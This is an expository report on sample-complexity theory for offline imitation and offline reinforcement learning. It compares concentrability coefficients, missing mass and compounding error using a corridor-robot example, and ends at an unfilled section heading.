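# State coverage versus trajectory count in offline imitation and offline reinforcement learning

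## Offline learning and three ways to count its data

Offline learning trains a decision-making policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no chance to collect more. The recordings may come from a person steering a robot by remote control or from the logs of an older controller. Researchers use offline learning where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) discusses the case of medical treatment, where letting a half-trained policy choose treatments could harm patients, but hospitals already hold records of what physicians chose.

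The two main branches of offline learning are offline imitation learning, which copies an expert, and offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards to look for a policy better than the one that produced the data. In both, people usually judge whether a dataset is large enough by counting demonstrations or hours. These counts don't measure coverage, which is how much of the data falls on the situations a good policy would meet. A dataset can grow for a long time without gaining coverage. For example, a thousand recordings of a robot in an empty corridor contain no information about what to do when a person is standing in it.

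### States, policies and returns

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the robot (or program, or physician) is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This last condition is called the Markov property, and it means that the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. For a robot crossing a corridor, the state could be its position and whether a person is in the way, and the actions could be to drive on or to stop. Each step also yields a reward, by convention a number between 0 and 1. The process ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon.

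A second version of the model has no final step. It multiplies each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the reward lies in the future, so distant rewards hardly count. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. It plays roughly the same role in their theorems as H does in the finite version.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Running a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, also called a demonstration when the policy is an expert's. One step of a trajectory (state, action, next state) is a transition. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, so it lies between 0 and H. A policy's return varies between trajectories because the starting state and the transitions are random, and the policy may be too. Theorists therefore judge a policy π by its expected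 return, J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H].

Occupancy measures how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, which may differ greatly between policies with similar returns. Let P_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Its occupancy is the average over the H steps, (1/H) × [P₁(s, a) + … + P_H(s, a)], which is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Some works compare each step's distribution separately instead of averaging, as *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) does for finite horizons. In a corridor where people rarely stand, nearly all of a sensible policy's occupancy is on states where the way is clear, and a small share is on states where a person is in the way.

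Suboptimality is the expected return of a target policy, either the best possible policy or the expert, minus that of the learned policy. Because it is a difference of averages, each situation affects it in proportion to how often it occurs. With rewards between 0 and 1, one run can lose at most H, whether the robot gets stuck behind a box or runs into somebody. A policy that fails every time it meets a person can therefore have a small suboptimality if people are rare enough. This matters for critical states such as a blocked corridor, which the robot seldom visits but where a wrong action greatly reduces the return.

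### Copying an expert, or improving on the log

In offline imitation, the data consist of states and the actions an expert took in them, with no rewards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as doing about as well as the expert on a reward function that the learner never observes. This is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. For example, it is easier to show a robot how to grasp a cup than to write a formula that scores every possible grasp. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction of the expert's action from the state. In its most basic form, it picks from a set of candidate policies the one that disagrees with the recorded actions on the smallest share of steps.

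Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their expert is an arbitrary policy, which need not be good. Suboptimality is measured against the expert, so a learner that exactly reproduces a clumsy operator has a suboptimality of zero.

Offline reinforcement learning learns from transitions and rewards. Any behaviour policy may have produced the transitions, whether or not it is known or competent. Much of the theory assumes that the learner knows the reward function in advance; Chen and colleagues do so for simplicity and say that dropping the assumption adds only moderate difficulty. The target is usually the optimal policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the hope of improving on naive imitation by exploiting the good parts of the recorded behaviour. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with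 onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and could make an onion and carrot soup without any new practice.

To do this, the learner has to estimate what would happen if it took actions that the data may not contain. Most machine learning assumes that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training cases. Here the purpose is to act differently from the recorded behavior, which makes that assumption less likely to hold.

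Offline imitation and offline reinforcement learning overlap when the data come from an excellent expert. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) place datasets on a range from pure expert data to data that cover every state and action, and note that most real datasets fall somewhere in between.

### What "offline" rules out

In offline learning, the learner cannot act in the environment while it trains, so it cannot try out an action or revisit a state where it is uncertain. It is deployed only after training has finished. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) characterizes the setting by a fixed log whose action assignments the analyst cannot change.

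In imitation learning, the learner may also be able to query the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore distinguish a "no-interaction" setting, where the learner gets demonstrations in advance and nothing else, from an "active" one, where it moves through the environment and queries the expert as it goes. Only the no-interaction setting is strictly offline. They also study an intermediate setting where the learner has the same demonstrations but knows the transition probabilities exactly, as it might with a very good simulator.

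Offline learning is sometimes confused with "off-policy" learning, which uses data from a policy other than the one being trained but often keeps collecting more. "Batch" learning can mean offline learning, or it can mean repeatedly updating the policy on one batch of data and then getting another. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" to avoid this confusion, and the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses that term.

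An offline learner cannot explore, so if the data contain nothing from the high-reward regions, it may have no way to find them, whatever algorithm it uses. Levine and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming adequate coverage, and noted that defining "adequate" formally was an open problem. A year later, Rashidinejad and colleagues based their guarantees on one candidate definition, the concentrability coefficient, which compares the target policy's occupancy with the data distribution.

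### How to read a guarantee

In a typical theorem in this field, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough samples. The number of samples needed is called the sample complexity. It depends on ε and δ, and usually on the number of states, the horizon and some measure of coverage.

ε is the tolerated loss, averaged over future runs, while δ concerns the dataset. If we collected the entire dataset afresh many times and trained a policy on each version, at most a fraction δ of those policies would miss the target. In practice there is only one dataset, and it may be one that produces such a policy. Other theorems drop δ and bound the suboptimality averaged over datasets, as Rajaraman and colleagues do in their main results.

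Such results hold for the worst problem in a class. An upper bound on sample complexity means that some algorithm succeeds on every problem in the class with that many samples. A lower bound means that with fewer samples, every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains that when the two bounds match, no algorithm under the same assumptions can do better than the one that achieves the upper bound, and theorists call that algorithm minimax optimal.

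For the discounted model, Li and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that agree only up to constant and logarithmic factors. The constant in the upper bound, which they call conservative, works out to about three million, while the one in the lower bound is 1/25,088. Theorems like this are a reliable guide to how the need for data grows when the horizon doubles or the coverage gets worse, but a poor guide to whether 1,000 demonstrations will be enough.

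Nearly all of them also assume that the data are drawn independently. Chen and colleagues model the dataset as state-action pairs drawn one at a time from a fixed distribution, each followed by a next state from the true environment. In a recorded trajectory, by contrast, each state follows from the one before. They say that they assume independence to simplify the exposition, and that the results often extend to a single long trajectory. Rashidinejad and colleagues justify the same assumption by experience replay, the common practice of feeding stored transitions to the learner in random order. That seems a weak justification for a fixed log, because shuffling changes the order in which the learner sees the transitions but not the few recording sessions they came from.

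A more realistic model treats whole trajectories as the independent units. Li and colleagues do this for finite horizons, so they must handle the dependence within each trajectory. They split the trajectories into two halves, use the first to work out how many transitions per state they can safely take from the second, and draw that many at random. The sampled transitions behave almost as if they were independent. Foster and colleagues find that, in the worst case, the prediction error of behaviour cloning does not fall as H grows, even though longer trajectories contain more recorded actions, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

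### One letter, several meanings

In this report, N is the number of trajectories and H is the number of steps in each, so the dataset has n = NH transitions. K is the number of sessions, where a session is a group of trajectories recorded in the same place on the same day, with the same operator and objects. Papers do not share a single convention for these quantities, so readers must convert their results to a common one before comparing them.

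| Work | Its symbol | What the symbol counts | Symbol used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | N | independent transitions | n |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | N | independent transitions | n |
| Li and colleagues, discounted model | N | independent transitions | n |
| Li and colleagues, finite horizon | K | independent trajectories | N |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | N | independent expert trajectories | N |
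| Foster and colleagues | n | expert trajectories | N |

Confusing transitions with trajectories changes a result by a factor of H. Li and colleagues state their finite-horizon result with the fourth power of H in the abstract and the third power in the theorem. Both are right, because the abstract counts transitions and the theorem counts trajectories. Rashidinejad and colleagues' summary of the imitation result by Rajaraman and colleagues is more misleading. It describes N, the number of trajectories, as "the total number of samples in the expert dataset". A reader who has just learned that a sample is a transition will take the result to be H times stronger than it is.

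The sampling models in the table don't include K. They assume that either the transitions or the trajectories are independent, and neither assumption holds for a recording session of 50 similar runs.

### A robot in a corridor

An invented example illustrates the difference. An expert steers a robot across a corridor in H = 50 steps. In 1 run in 200 (probability p = 0.005), a person blocks the way and the expert stops the robot. In all other runs, the expert drives through. The robot learns from N = 1,000 such demonstrations by behaviour cloning.

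The team recorded the runs in K = 20 sessions of 50 runs each. In each session, a person blocks the corridor in all 50 runs or in none. Over a very large number of sessions, the corridor would still be blocked in 1 run in 200. In the decision process, each run should begin with its own random draw of whether the corridor is blocked. This dataset has only 20 such draws, each shared by 50 runs.

The same files can be accurately described in three ways. They hold 50,000 transitions, the number the training software reports because it processes one state and one action per step. They hold 1,000 demonstrations, the number a paper on imitation learning would give in its abstract. They also hold 20 sessions, the number of times anyone checked whether a person was in the corridor.

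A theorem that assumes independent transitions would use the first number, and one that assumes independent trajectories would use the second, but this dataset satisfies neither assumption. Statisticians would instead use its effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. That leaves the question of which of the three numbers, if any, a guarantee can use, and whether it is the same number for steering down a clear corridor as for stopping in front of a person.

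## How coverage enters the guarantees of offline reinforcement learning

The guarantees of offline reinforcement learning depend on the sample size divided by a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the target policy, rather than on a raw count of transitions, demonstrations or sessions. The sample size is usually the number of transitions, n. A log of 50,000 transitions may therefore have an effective sample size of 50,000, 500 or zero, depending on the coefficient.

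### The concentrability coefficient

Let d(s, a) be the target policy's occupancy. Let μ(s, a) be the data distribution, meaning the probability that a transition picked at random from the behaviour policy's runs starts in state s with action a. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C* = max over all (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as zero and any positive number divided by zero as infinity. Pairs that the target policy never visits therefore don't affect C*, but C* is infinite if the target policy visits even one pair that the behaviour policy never produces. Because both distributions sum to 1, C* is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are identical.

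Older analyses took the maximum over every possible policy as well as every state-action pair. In the corridor, one possible policy drives into whoever is standing there. A careful operator's log never includes that, so its all-policy coefficient is infinite, however long it is. C* is computed only for the policy that stops, so the same log can have a C* of 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that C* is also at most 1/μ_min for exploratory data in which every pair has a probability of at least μ_min.

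### From visit counts to a guarantee

If the log holds n independent transitions, a state-action pair with data probability μ(s, a) appears about nμ(s, a) times. Li and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair with an expected count above 8 log(n/δ) appears at least one-twelfth as often as expected. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, that threshold is about 110 expected appearances. Their lemma doesn't guarantee that pairs below this threshold appear at all.

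The learner estimates the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, by averaging over the times (s, a) appears in the log. An average of m independent observations typically has an error of about 1/√m, relative to the range of the observations. The pair (s, a) appears about nμ(s, a) times, so the error in its estimate is about 1/√(nμ(s, a)), which is largest for the pairs that appear least often.

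An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated reward can fail when some actions are rare in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one step, in which the learner chooses an action (an "arm") and receives a reward. The best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a bad arm appears in the log only once and happened to give 1, its estimated reward is twice that of the best arm. They prove that for any sample size of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best arm makes up about 91% of the data, yet choosing the arm with the highest estimate still loses almost 0.3 in reward on average.

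A pessimistic algorithm corrects for this by subtracting from each estimate r̂(a) a penalty b(a) that shrinks as the arm's count grows. The result is a lower confidence bound on the arm's true reward r(a), and the algorithm picks the arm with the highest bound. If the penalty is 1/√m for an arm that appears m times, an arm that appears 900 times and always gives a reward of 1/2 has a lower bound of about 0.47, while the lucky arm that appears once has a lower bound of zero.

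The benefit follows from one line of algebra. Suppose that every estimate lies within its penalty of the truth, and write a for the best arm and â for the arm the algorithm picks. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a).

The middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The loss is at most 2b(a), and this bound depends only on how well the data cover the best arm.

In problems with many steps, the algorithm works backwards through time or repeats its updates until they converge, subtracting a penalty at every state-action pair. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the suboptimality is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the target policy's path, plus an error that vanishes with more updates. It is therefore enough for the data to cover the states and actions that the target policy visits.

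Now replace each penalty by 1/√(nμ(s, a)) and average over the target policy's occupancy. An optimal policy can be deterministic, with one action per state, so the average has only S terms, where S is the number of states. By the definition of C*, μ(s, a) is at least d(s, a)/C*, and so

Σ d(s, a) / √(nμ(s, a)) ≤ √(C*/n) × Σ √d(s, a) ≤ √(SC*/n).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that if S numbers sum to 1, their square roots sum to at most √S. The worst case is a policy that spends equal time in every state, since the data then have to be spread just as thinly.

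The horizon contributes two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted model. Values can be that large, which scales up each penalty, and errors accumulate over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. This simple argument therefore gives a suboptimality of about √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁴n)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

Jiang and Xie reach the same square root of C*/n without counting visits to individual states. Their learner chooses from a set of candidate value functions. The data limit the chosen candidate's squared error under μ, and moving from μ to the target policy's occupancy multiplies that squared error by at most the concentrability coefficient. In their bound, the logarithm of the number of candidates replaces S. The bound also requires a further condition on the candidates, and without such conditions even a finite C* may not be enough.

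Safety constraints can bring back part of the coverage requirement that pessimism removes. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) considers a learner that must earn a high reward while keeping other quantities, such as a safety score, above set thresholds. A common approach adjusts the weight on each constraint according to how far the current policy violates it. The learner then has to evaluate every intermediate policy, including those the data do not cover, which in effect requires strong coverage again. The paper's method avoids this by searching over occupancies, and needs the data to cover only an optimal policy.

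### Upper and lower bounds

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality of their pessimistic algorithm is at most about √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵n)) for every C*. The factor 1 − γ is raised to the fifth power rather than the fourth because the algorithm uses a fresh part of the dataset for each update, which simplifies the proof but wastes data.

When C* exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/n, the bound improves to S/((1 − γ)⁴n). Doubling the data then halves the bound, whereas it divides the general bound by only about 1.4. In such a log almost every recorded action is the target policy's, so the learner hardly has to compare actions. The remaining loss comes from states where the right action never appears in the log. A state with probability p is missing from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than 1/n. Together, S such states contribute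 less than S/n. Behaviour cloning has a similar guarantee for N expert trajectories, of order SH²/N.

Their lower bound has a term for each of these effects. On some problem, every algorithm loses at least about

S/((1 − γ)²n) + √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³n)).

Ignoring the horizon, the two bounds agree when C* is very close to 1 and when it is clearly above 1, but not in between. At C* = 1.01, the upper bound contains √1.01 and the lower bound √0.01, so they differ by a factor of about ten in the loss and about a hundred in the data needed. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is tight. They prove this for contextual bandits, which have many states but only one step, and work out a three-step example that supports it.

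They also show why a learner cannot just copy the most common action. With a single state and C* below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data, so picking the most frequent arm works extremely well. With more states, wrong actions can be concentrated in a few of them. For any C* between 1 and 2, there is a contextual bandit in which the majority rule loses at least C* − 1 even with unlimited data. Even if 90% of a log comes from an expert, almost all the recorded actions in some states can be wrong, and the learner needs rewards to detect this.

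Li and colleagues closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds in their dependence on the horizon. They prove that about SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions are enough for a suboptimality of ε, or H⁴SC*/ε² in the finite-horizon model, with matching lower bounds up to constants and logarithms. Reusing the whole dataset in every update removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and a penalty that adapts to how much the next state's value varies removes another. Earlier algorithms reached the best rate only after a large initial sample (of order H⁹SC* for one of them), but theirs has no such threshold. When almost all the logged data comes from the target policy, the S/n bound is still better for large n.

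These formulas require far more data than most teams have. If the corridor has 50 positions, each with or without a person in the way, then S = 100. For a loss of 5 out of a maximum return of 50, and with perfect coverage, the finite-horizon formula gives H³S/ε² = 500,000 runs before constants and logarithms. An ordinary corridor is much easier than this worst case, but the number of runs needed is still proportional to C* in practice.

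Li and colleagues state their results with a slightly smaller quantity, the clipped coefficient:

C*_clipped = max over all (s, a) of min{d(s, a), 1/S} / μ(s, a)

Clipping relaxes the coverage requirement for common states but not for rare ones. Even if the target policy spends half of its time in one state, the data need to contain that state only in proportion to 1/S. This is enough because a state-action pair with data probability 1/(SC) has an error of about √(SC/n), and averaging errors of that size cannot produce a larger one, however much weight the state carries. The clipped coefficient can fall below 1, to about 1/S, if the target policy spends nearly all its time in very few states.

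### Reading n/C* as an effective sample size

Since √(SC*/n) equals √(S/(n/C*)), a log of n transitions has the same general guarantee as n/C* transitions from the target policy. For this guarantee, n/C* can be read as an effective sample size.

In the corridor example, reading n/C* as a sample size is exactly right for stopping in front of a person. Suppose a team has a log, recorded mostly at night, in which the pair "blocked, stop" occurs in 1 run in 20,000. During the day, when the robot will work, the target policy meets this pair in 1 run in 200. If a blocked run looks the same in both cases, the number of steps the robot spends waiting cancels out, and the ratio is 0.005/0.00005 = 100. A log of 1,000 runs would contain 0.05 cases on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 95%. Dividing 1,000 by 100 makes the log equivalent to 10 daytime runs, which would also contain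 0.05 cases on average.

C* is a maximum, so a single number for the whole log describes its worst-covered state-action pair. That number is wrong by a factor of 100 for driving down a clear corridor, which nearly all 1,000 runs show. The table compares three logs of 1,000 runs, treating each run as one draw of either "clear" or "blocked", with the right action taken in both cases.

| Log | Blocked runs | Expected blocked cases | C* | Clipped C* | 1,000/C* |
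|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Daytime, by the expert | 1 in 200 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Person staged in half the runs | 1 in 2 | 500 | 1.99 | 1 | 503 |

Staging a person in half of the runs halves the dataset's value as measured by 1,000/C*, even though the dataset now has a hundred times as many critical cases as the expert's log and still has 500 clear runs. The clipped coefficient corrects this, but neither coefficient accounts for how much a mistake in front of a person matters.

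An average can be a better measure than a maximum if the aim is expected return. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that averages the squared ratio over the data distribution and never exceeds the maximum. For the night log it is about 1.5, against a C* of 100. The possible loss in expected return is also small, at most 0.005 × 50 = 0.25. Rashidinejad and colleagues mention a similar relaxation that bounds the ratio on only part of the state-action space and adds a term to the guarantee for the rest. In the corridor, the rest is where a person is present, which is a reason for caution about accepting the relaxation.

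The reading also fails near C* = 1. On-target data would have the faster S/n rate, so moving from C* = 1 to C* = 2 can worsen the bound much more than losing half the sample would. In a contextual bandit with S = 100 and n = 50,000, the bound rises from about 0.002 to about 0.045.

C* also ignores how random the transitions are. For large samples, Li and colleagues derive a bound in which each state's contribution depends on its own coverage and on the variance of the next state's value after the target policy's action. If that action always leads to the same next state, the variance is zero and the leading term for the original state disappears, so a few examples are enough there whatever C* is.

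The ratio n/C* is only as reliable as n, because C* corrects for data drawn from the wrong distribution but not for dependence between runs. In the running example, the expert's log has C* = 1 in the long run, yet there is about a 90% chance that none of its 20 sessions includes a blocked corridor.

A team also cannot always calculate C* from its own log. Li and colleagues give an example with two steps and N trajectories, in which the behaviour policy tries one of two opening actions with probability 1/N. If that rare action is the better one, C* = N. If it is the worse one, C* = 1 + 1/(N − 1). With probability of about 1/e, or 37%, the rare action never appears in the log, and the team cannot tell whether the dataset is nearly perfect or nearly useless. The pessimistic algorithm can still run, since it does not take C* as an input, but the team will not know whether the guarantee is any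 good.

### More data from the same source

C* compares two probability distributions, d and μ, neither of which depends on n. The target policy determines d, while the behaviour policy and the recording conditions determine μ. Running the same behaviour policy for longer produces more draws from the same μ, so n grows but C* does not change.

More data help as long as C* is finite, because n/C* grows in proportion to n. But with a C* of 100, the team needs 100 times as many transitions as with perfect coverage, and with an infinite C*, no amount is enough. The team would have to record 20,000 night runs to expect one blocked corridor. If a colleague stands in the way for five runs, the team gets as many blocked cases as it would expect from 100,000 more night runs. This also lowers C* from 100 to almost exactly 1, because about 5 of the 1,005 runs are now blocked.

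Pessimism cannot make up for cases missing from the log. If it contains no blocked corridor, every action in a blocked corridor gets the maximum penalty and a lower bound of zero. All the actions then tie in the algorithm of Li and colleagues, so the robot may drive on instead of stopping. The pessimism applies only to the algorithm's estimates, and a robot that runs it may still behave recklessly.

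### The combination lock

Coverage can also be very poor when the environment has no rare events. Consider a lock with 20 steps and two actions at each step. One action leads to the next step and the other to a dead end, and only the correct action at the last step earns a reward. A behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random opens the lock on average once in 2²⁰ runs, or about 1.05 million. The optimal policy opens it every time, so the ratio at the last step, and therefore C*, is 2²⁰.

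One thousand random runs have about a 0.1% chance of containing a success. Half of them fail at the first step and a quarter at the second, and typically only about one gets past the tenth. The log therefore has plenty of data about the beginning of the lock but none about the end. A learner that could choose its own actions would need at most 21 runs, because each failure reveals the right action at one more step.

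In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general lower bound. Suppose someone has to choose the behaviour policy in advance, without knowing the environment. With A actions, S states and H steps, any algorithm that reliably gets within ε of optimal then needs at least on the order of

A^min(S − 1, H) × ln(1/δ) / ε²

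episodes in the worst case, where an episode is one trajectory. The lock has 20 working states and a dead end, so S − 1 and H are both 20 and the first factor is 2²⁰.

Their proof constructs a lock against the chosen behaviour policy. In each state, the right action is the one that policy picks least often, with probability at most 1/A. In the version for discounted rewards, two such locks differ only in whether the reward at the end averages +1 or −1. Without runs that reach the end, no algorithm can tell whether opening the lock is worthwhile. If the lock is not known in advance, uniformly random behaviour is the best choice in the worst case, because favouring some actions makes the least likely action, which the worst-case lock requires, even less likely.

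Xiao and colleagues also show that even if the behaviour policy is within 2ε of optimal, learning a policy within ε of optimal can take exponentially many episodes, because the remaining improvement may require a long sequence of actions that the behaviour policy rarely completes.

These results are compatible with the bounds of Li and colleagues, which are only proportional to C*, because C* itself can be exponentially large. Xiao and colleagues prove that under uniformly random behaviour, the ratio at any step is at most A^min(H, S), and that the number of episodes needed exceeds their lower bound by at most polynomial and logarithmic factors. If either the horizon or the number of states is small, a manageable number of random episodes can be enough. If a simulator could sample all 42 state-action pairs of the lock equally often, C* would be only 2.1.

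A long horizon alone does not cause the problem. Jiang and Xie describe a task with one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. Over 20 steps, random behaviour produces any particular sequence of actions as rarely as it opens the lock, but each action appears in half of the transitions, so C* is only 2. Importance sampling, which reweights whole recorded trajectories to imitate another policy, still incurs a factor of 2²⁰ because it requires complete sequences to match. Methods that use the Markov property can instead combine steps from different runs. They have little to combine in the lock, because a wrong action also prevents the run from reaching any later state.

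How often real logs resemble the lock is less clear. Xiao and colleagues observe that successful benchmark results almost always come from data produced by a noisy, nearly optimal policy, and they call such data collection unrealistic. Their objection is fair for logs of random or untrained behaviour, but less so for human demonstrations, because the person usually knows the combination. A single expert run shows the right action at all 20 steps, while a million random runs have only about a 61% chance of including even one run that does.

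## What a number of expert trajectories guarantees in imitation

Judging a dataset by its number of trajectories works best when the trajectories are expert demonstrations. Suppose an expert records N independent runs and the learned policy will later work under the same conditions. The expert is then both the behaviour policy and the target policy, so the data distribution equals the target's occupancy and C* is 1. With no poor coverage to correct for, N alone is enough to bound the suboptimality for a given horizon and problem size.

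### States that the data lack

A deterministic expert always chooses the same action in the same state at the same step. The simplest form of behaviour cloning keeps a separate entry for every state and step and copies the recorded action wherever there is one. With such an expert, this method can err only in a state that no recorded run visited at that step, where it must choose an action without data.

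Rajaraman and colleagues work out how often the expert visits such states. If the expert is in state s at a given step with probability p(s), the probability that a new run is in an unseen state at this step is, on average over datasets,

Σ p(s)(1 − p(s))^N,

where the sum runs over all S states and the second factor is the chance that all N runs miss the state. Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen states the missing mass.

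States add little to this sum if they are common, because the data almost certainly contain them, or very rare, because a new run will hardly ever visit them. A state with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^N, which is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), or about one expected appearance in the dataset. This maximum is less than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718, so the expected missing mass at one step is at most S/(eN), whatever the distribution.

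Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, show that no bound of this kind can be improved by more than a constant factor. Once N is somewhat larger than S, the worst distribution has one common state and S − 1 equally rare ones, each with a probability just above 1/(N + 1). With 200 states and 1,000 runs, about 73 of the 199 rare states don't appear in the data, and their combined probability is about 7%.

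C* is 1 in this example, even though more than a third of the states are missing from the sample, because C* describes the data distribution and not the sample drawn from it. The missing mass also produces the S/n term that remains in the bounds of Rashidinejad and colleagues when C* = 1.

If the 1,000 demonstrations in the corridor were independent, the chance that none of them shows a person in the way would be 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The blocked corridor would then add 0.00003 to the expected missing mass, about a tenth of the most that a single state can add.

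### Compounding errors

The missing mass concerns one step, but a run has H steps and a single wrong action can spoil all the later ones. To see what this costs, compare a new run by the expert with a run by the learner that meets the same random events. As long as the expert's run stays in states that the data contain, the learner takes the same actions and ends up in the same places. The chance that the run meets an unseen state at any of its H steps is at most the sum of the H missing masses, or HS/(eN). In the worst case, the learner then loses the whole return, which is at most H. Averaged over datasets, the suboptimality is therefore at most

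SH²/(eN).

Rajaraman and colleagues obtain the same rate with a slightly larger constant. They combine the missing mass with Ross and Bagnell's 2010 theorem that a learner loses at most H²ε if it takes the wrong action with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the rewards the learner may lose after it. This quadratic growth with the horizon is known as compounding error.

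For example, suppose a learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step and earns no reward after its first mistake. Over 50 steps, it makes a mistake in about 5% of runs and loses about 1.25 in expected return. Over 100 steps, it loses about 4.9, almost four times as much.

### A matching lower bound

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm loses at least a constant times SH²/N. Their hard problem has one common state, S − 2 rare states with probability 1/(N + 1) each, and a dead end. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new randomly drawn state. Any other action leads to the dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the run.

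The right action for each state and step is chosen at random, so the data don't reveal the right action for any state and step they don't include. With two actions, the learner guesses wrong half the time in these unseen cases. For S = 200 states, H = 50 steps and N = 1,000 expert trajectories, the state at each step has about a 7% chance of being unseen, and about 98% of new expert runs would contain at least one unseen state.

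The bound holds even if the learner can move through the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. If the learner departs from the expert's action, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that episode. Its best choice is therefore to follow the expert throughout, which produces N ordinary demonstrations. This result depends on mistakes being irreversible, so a robot that can return after a wrong turn may gain a lot from asking the expert.

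Knowing the transition probabilities lowers the worst-case bound to about SH^(3/2)/N when the expert is deterministic. The algorithm that achieves this copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the data. It uses the other half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state after passing through a state missing from the first half. It then uses the known transition probabilities to choose actions in the missing states that lead to the same states about as often as the expert's do.

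### One policy for all steps

The bound SH²/N treats each state at each step as a separate problem, but most learned policies apply the same rule at every step. A neural network that steers a robot, for example, usually responds to a camera image the same way at step 3 as at step 40. If the expert's action also depends only on the state, the data need to contain a state only once, at any step.

The missing-mass argument then applies to whole runs. Let q(s) be the probability that a run visits state s at least once. The probability that a new run visits s but all N recorded runs miss it is q(s)(1 − q(s))^N, which is again less than 1/(eN). The chance that a new run contains any unseen state is therefore at most S/(eN). Because this bound covers the whole run instead of each step, the suboptimality is at most HS/(eN), which is smaller by a factor of H.

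Foster and colleagues prove bounds of this type for any finite set Π of candidate policies that contains the expert, so the learner doesn't need a table of states. When all the policies are deterministic, the argument is short. Suppose that a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction q of the expert's runs. It matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). The chance that any such candidate matches them all is at most |Π|e^(−qN), where |Π| is the number of candidates. This equals δ when q = log(|Π|/δ)/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that matches all the demonstrations therefore goes wrong in at most this fraction of runs, and its suboptimality is at most

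H log(|Π|/δ)/N.

Older analyses bounded the average error per step by about log|Π|/N, then multiplied it by H² to account for compounding errors. An average error of that size could come from a policy that makes one mistake per run in a fraction H log|Π|/N of runs. A policy that matches all N demonstrations almost certainly makes mistakes in fewer runs than that.

The paper's main theorem covers behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of −log of the probability that a policy gives to each recorded action. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so minimising this loss selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. The Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy's trajectory distribution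 and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N. For a deterministic expert, the suboptimality is at most 4H times this squared distance, and the final bound is 8H log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

The guarantee for the logarithmic loss has a larger constant, but it is somewhat more robust to imperfect training. If the learner only counts mistakes and training stops slightly short of the minimum, the remaining error can compound and reintroduce the factor of H. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss, the error from imperfect training is not multiplied by this factor.

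The logarithmic loss also works for stochastic experts, but the guarantee weakens to about H√(log|Π|/N), so halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable in the worst case, even with only two candidate policies.

Rajaraman and colleagues, however, give a bound of SH² log(N)/N for stochastic experts, which falls faster as N grows. The two results are compatible because this bound applies to the average over datasets. A learner that copies the observed action frequencies does worse than the expert on some datasets and better on others. These differences largely cancel in the average, but a team with a single dataset cannot rely on that cancellation.

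### Why 50 steps are not 50 samples

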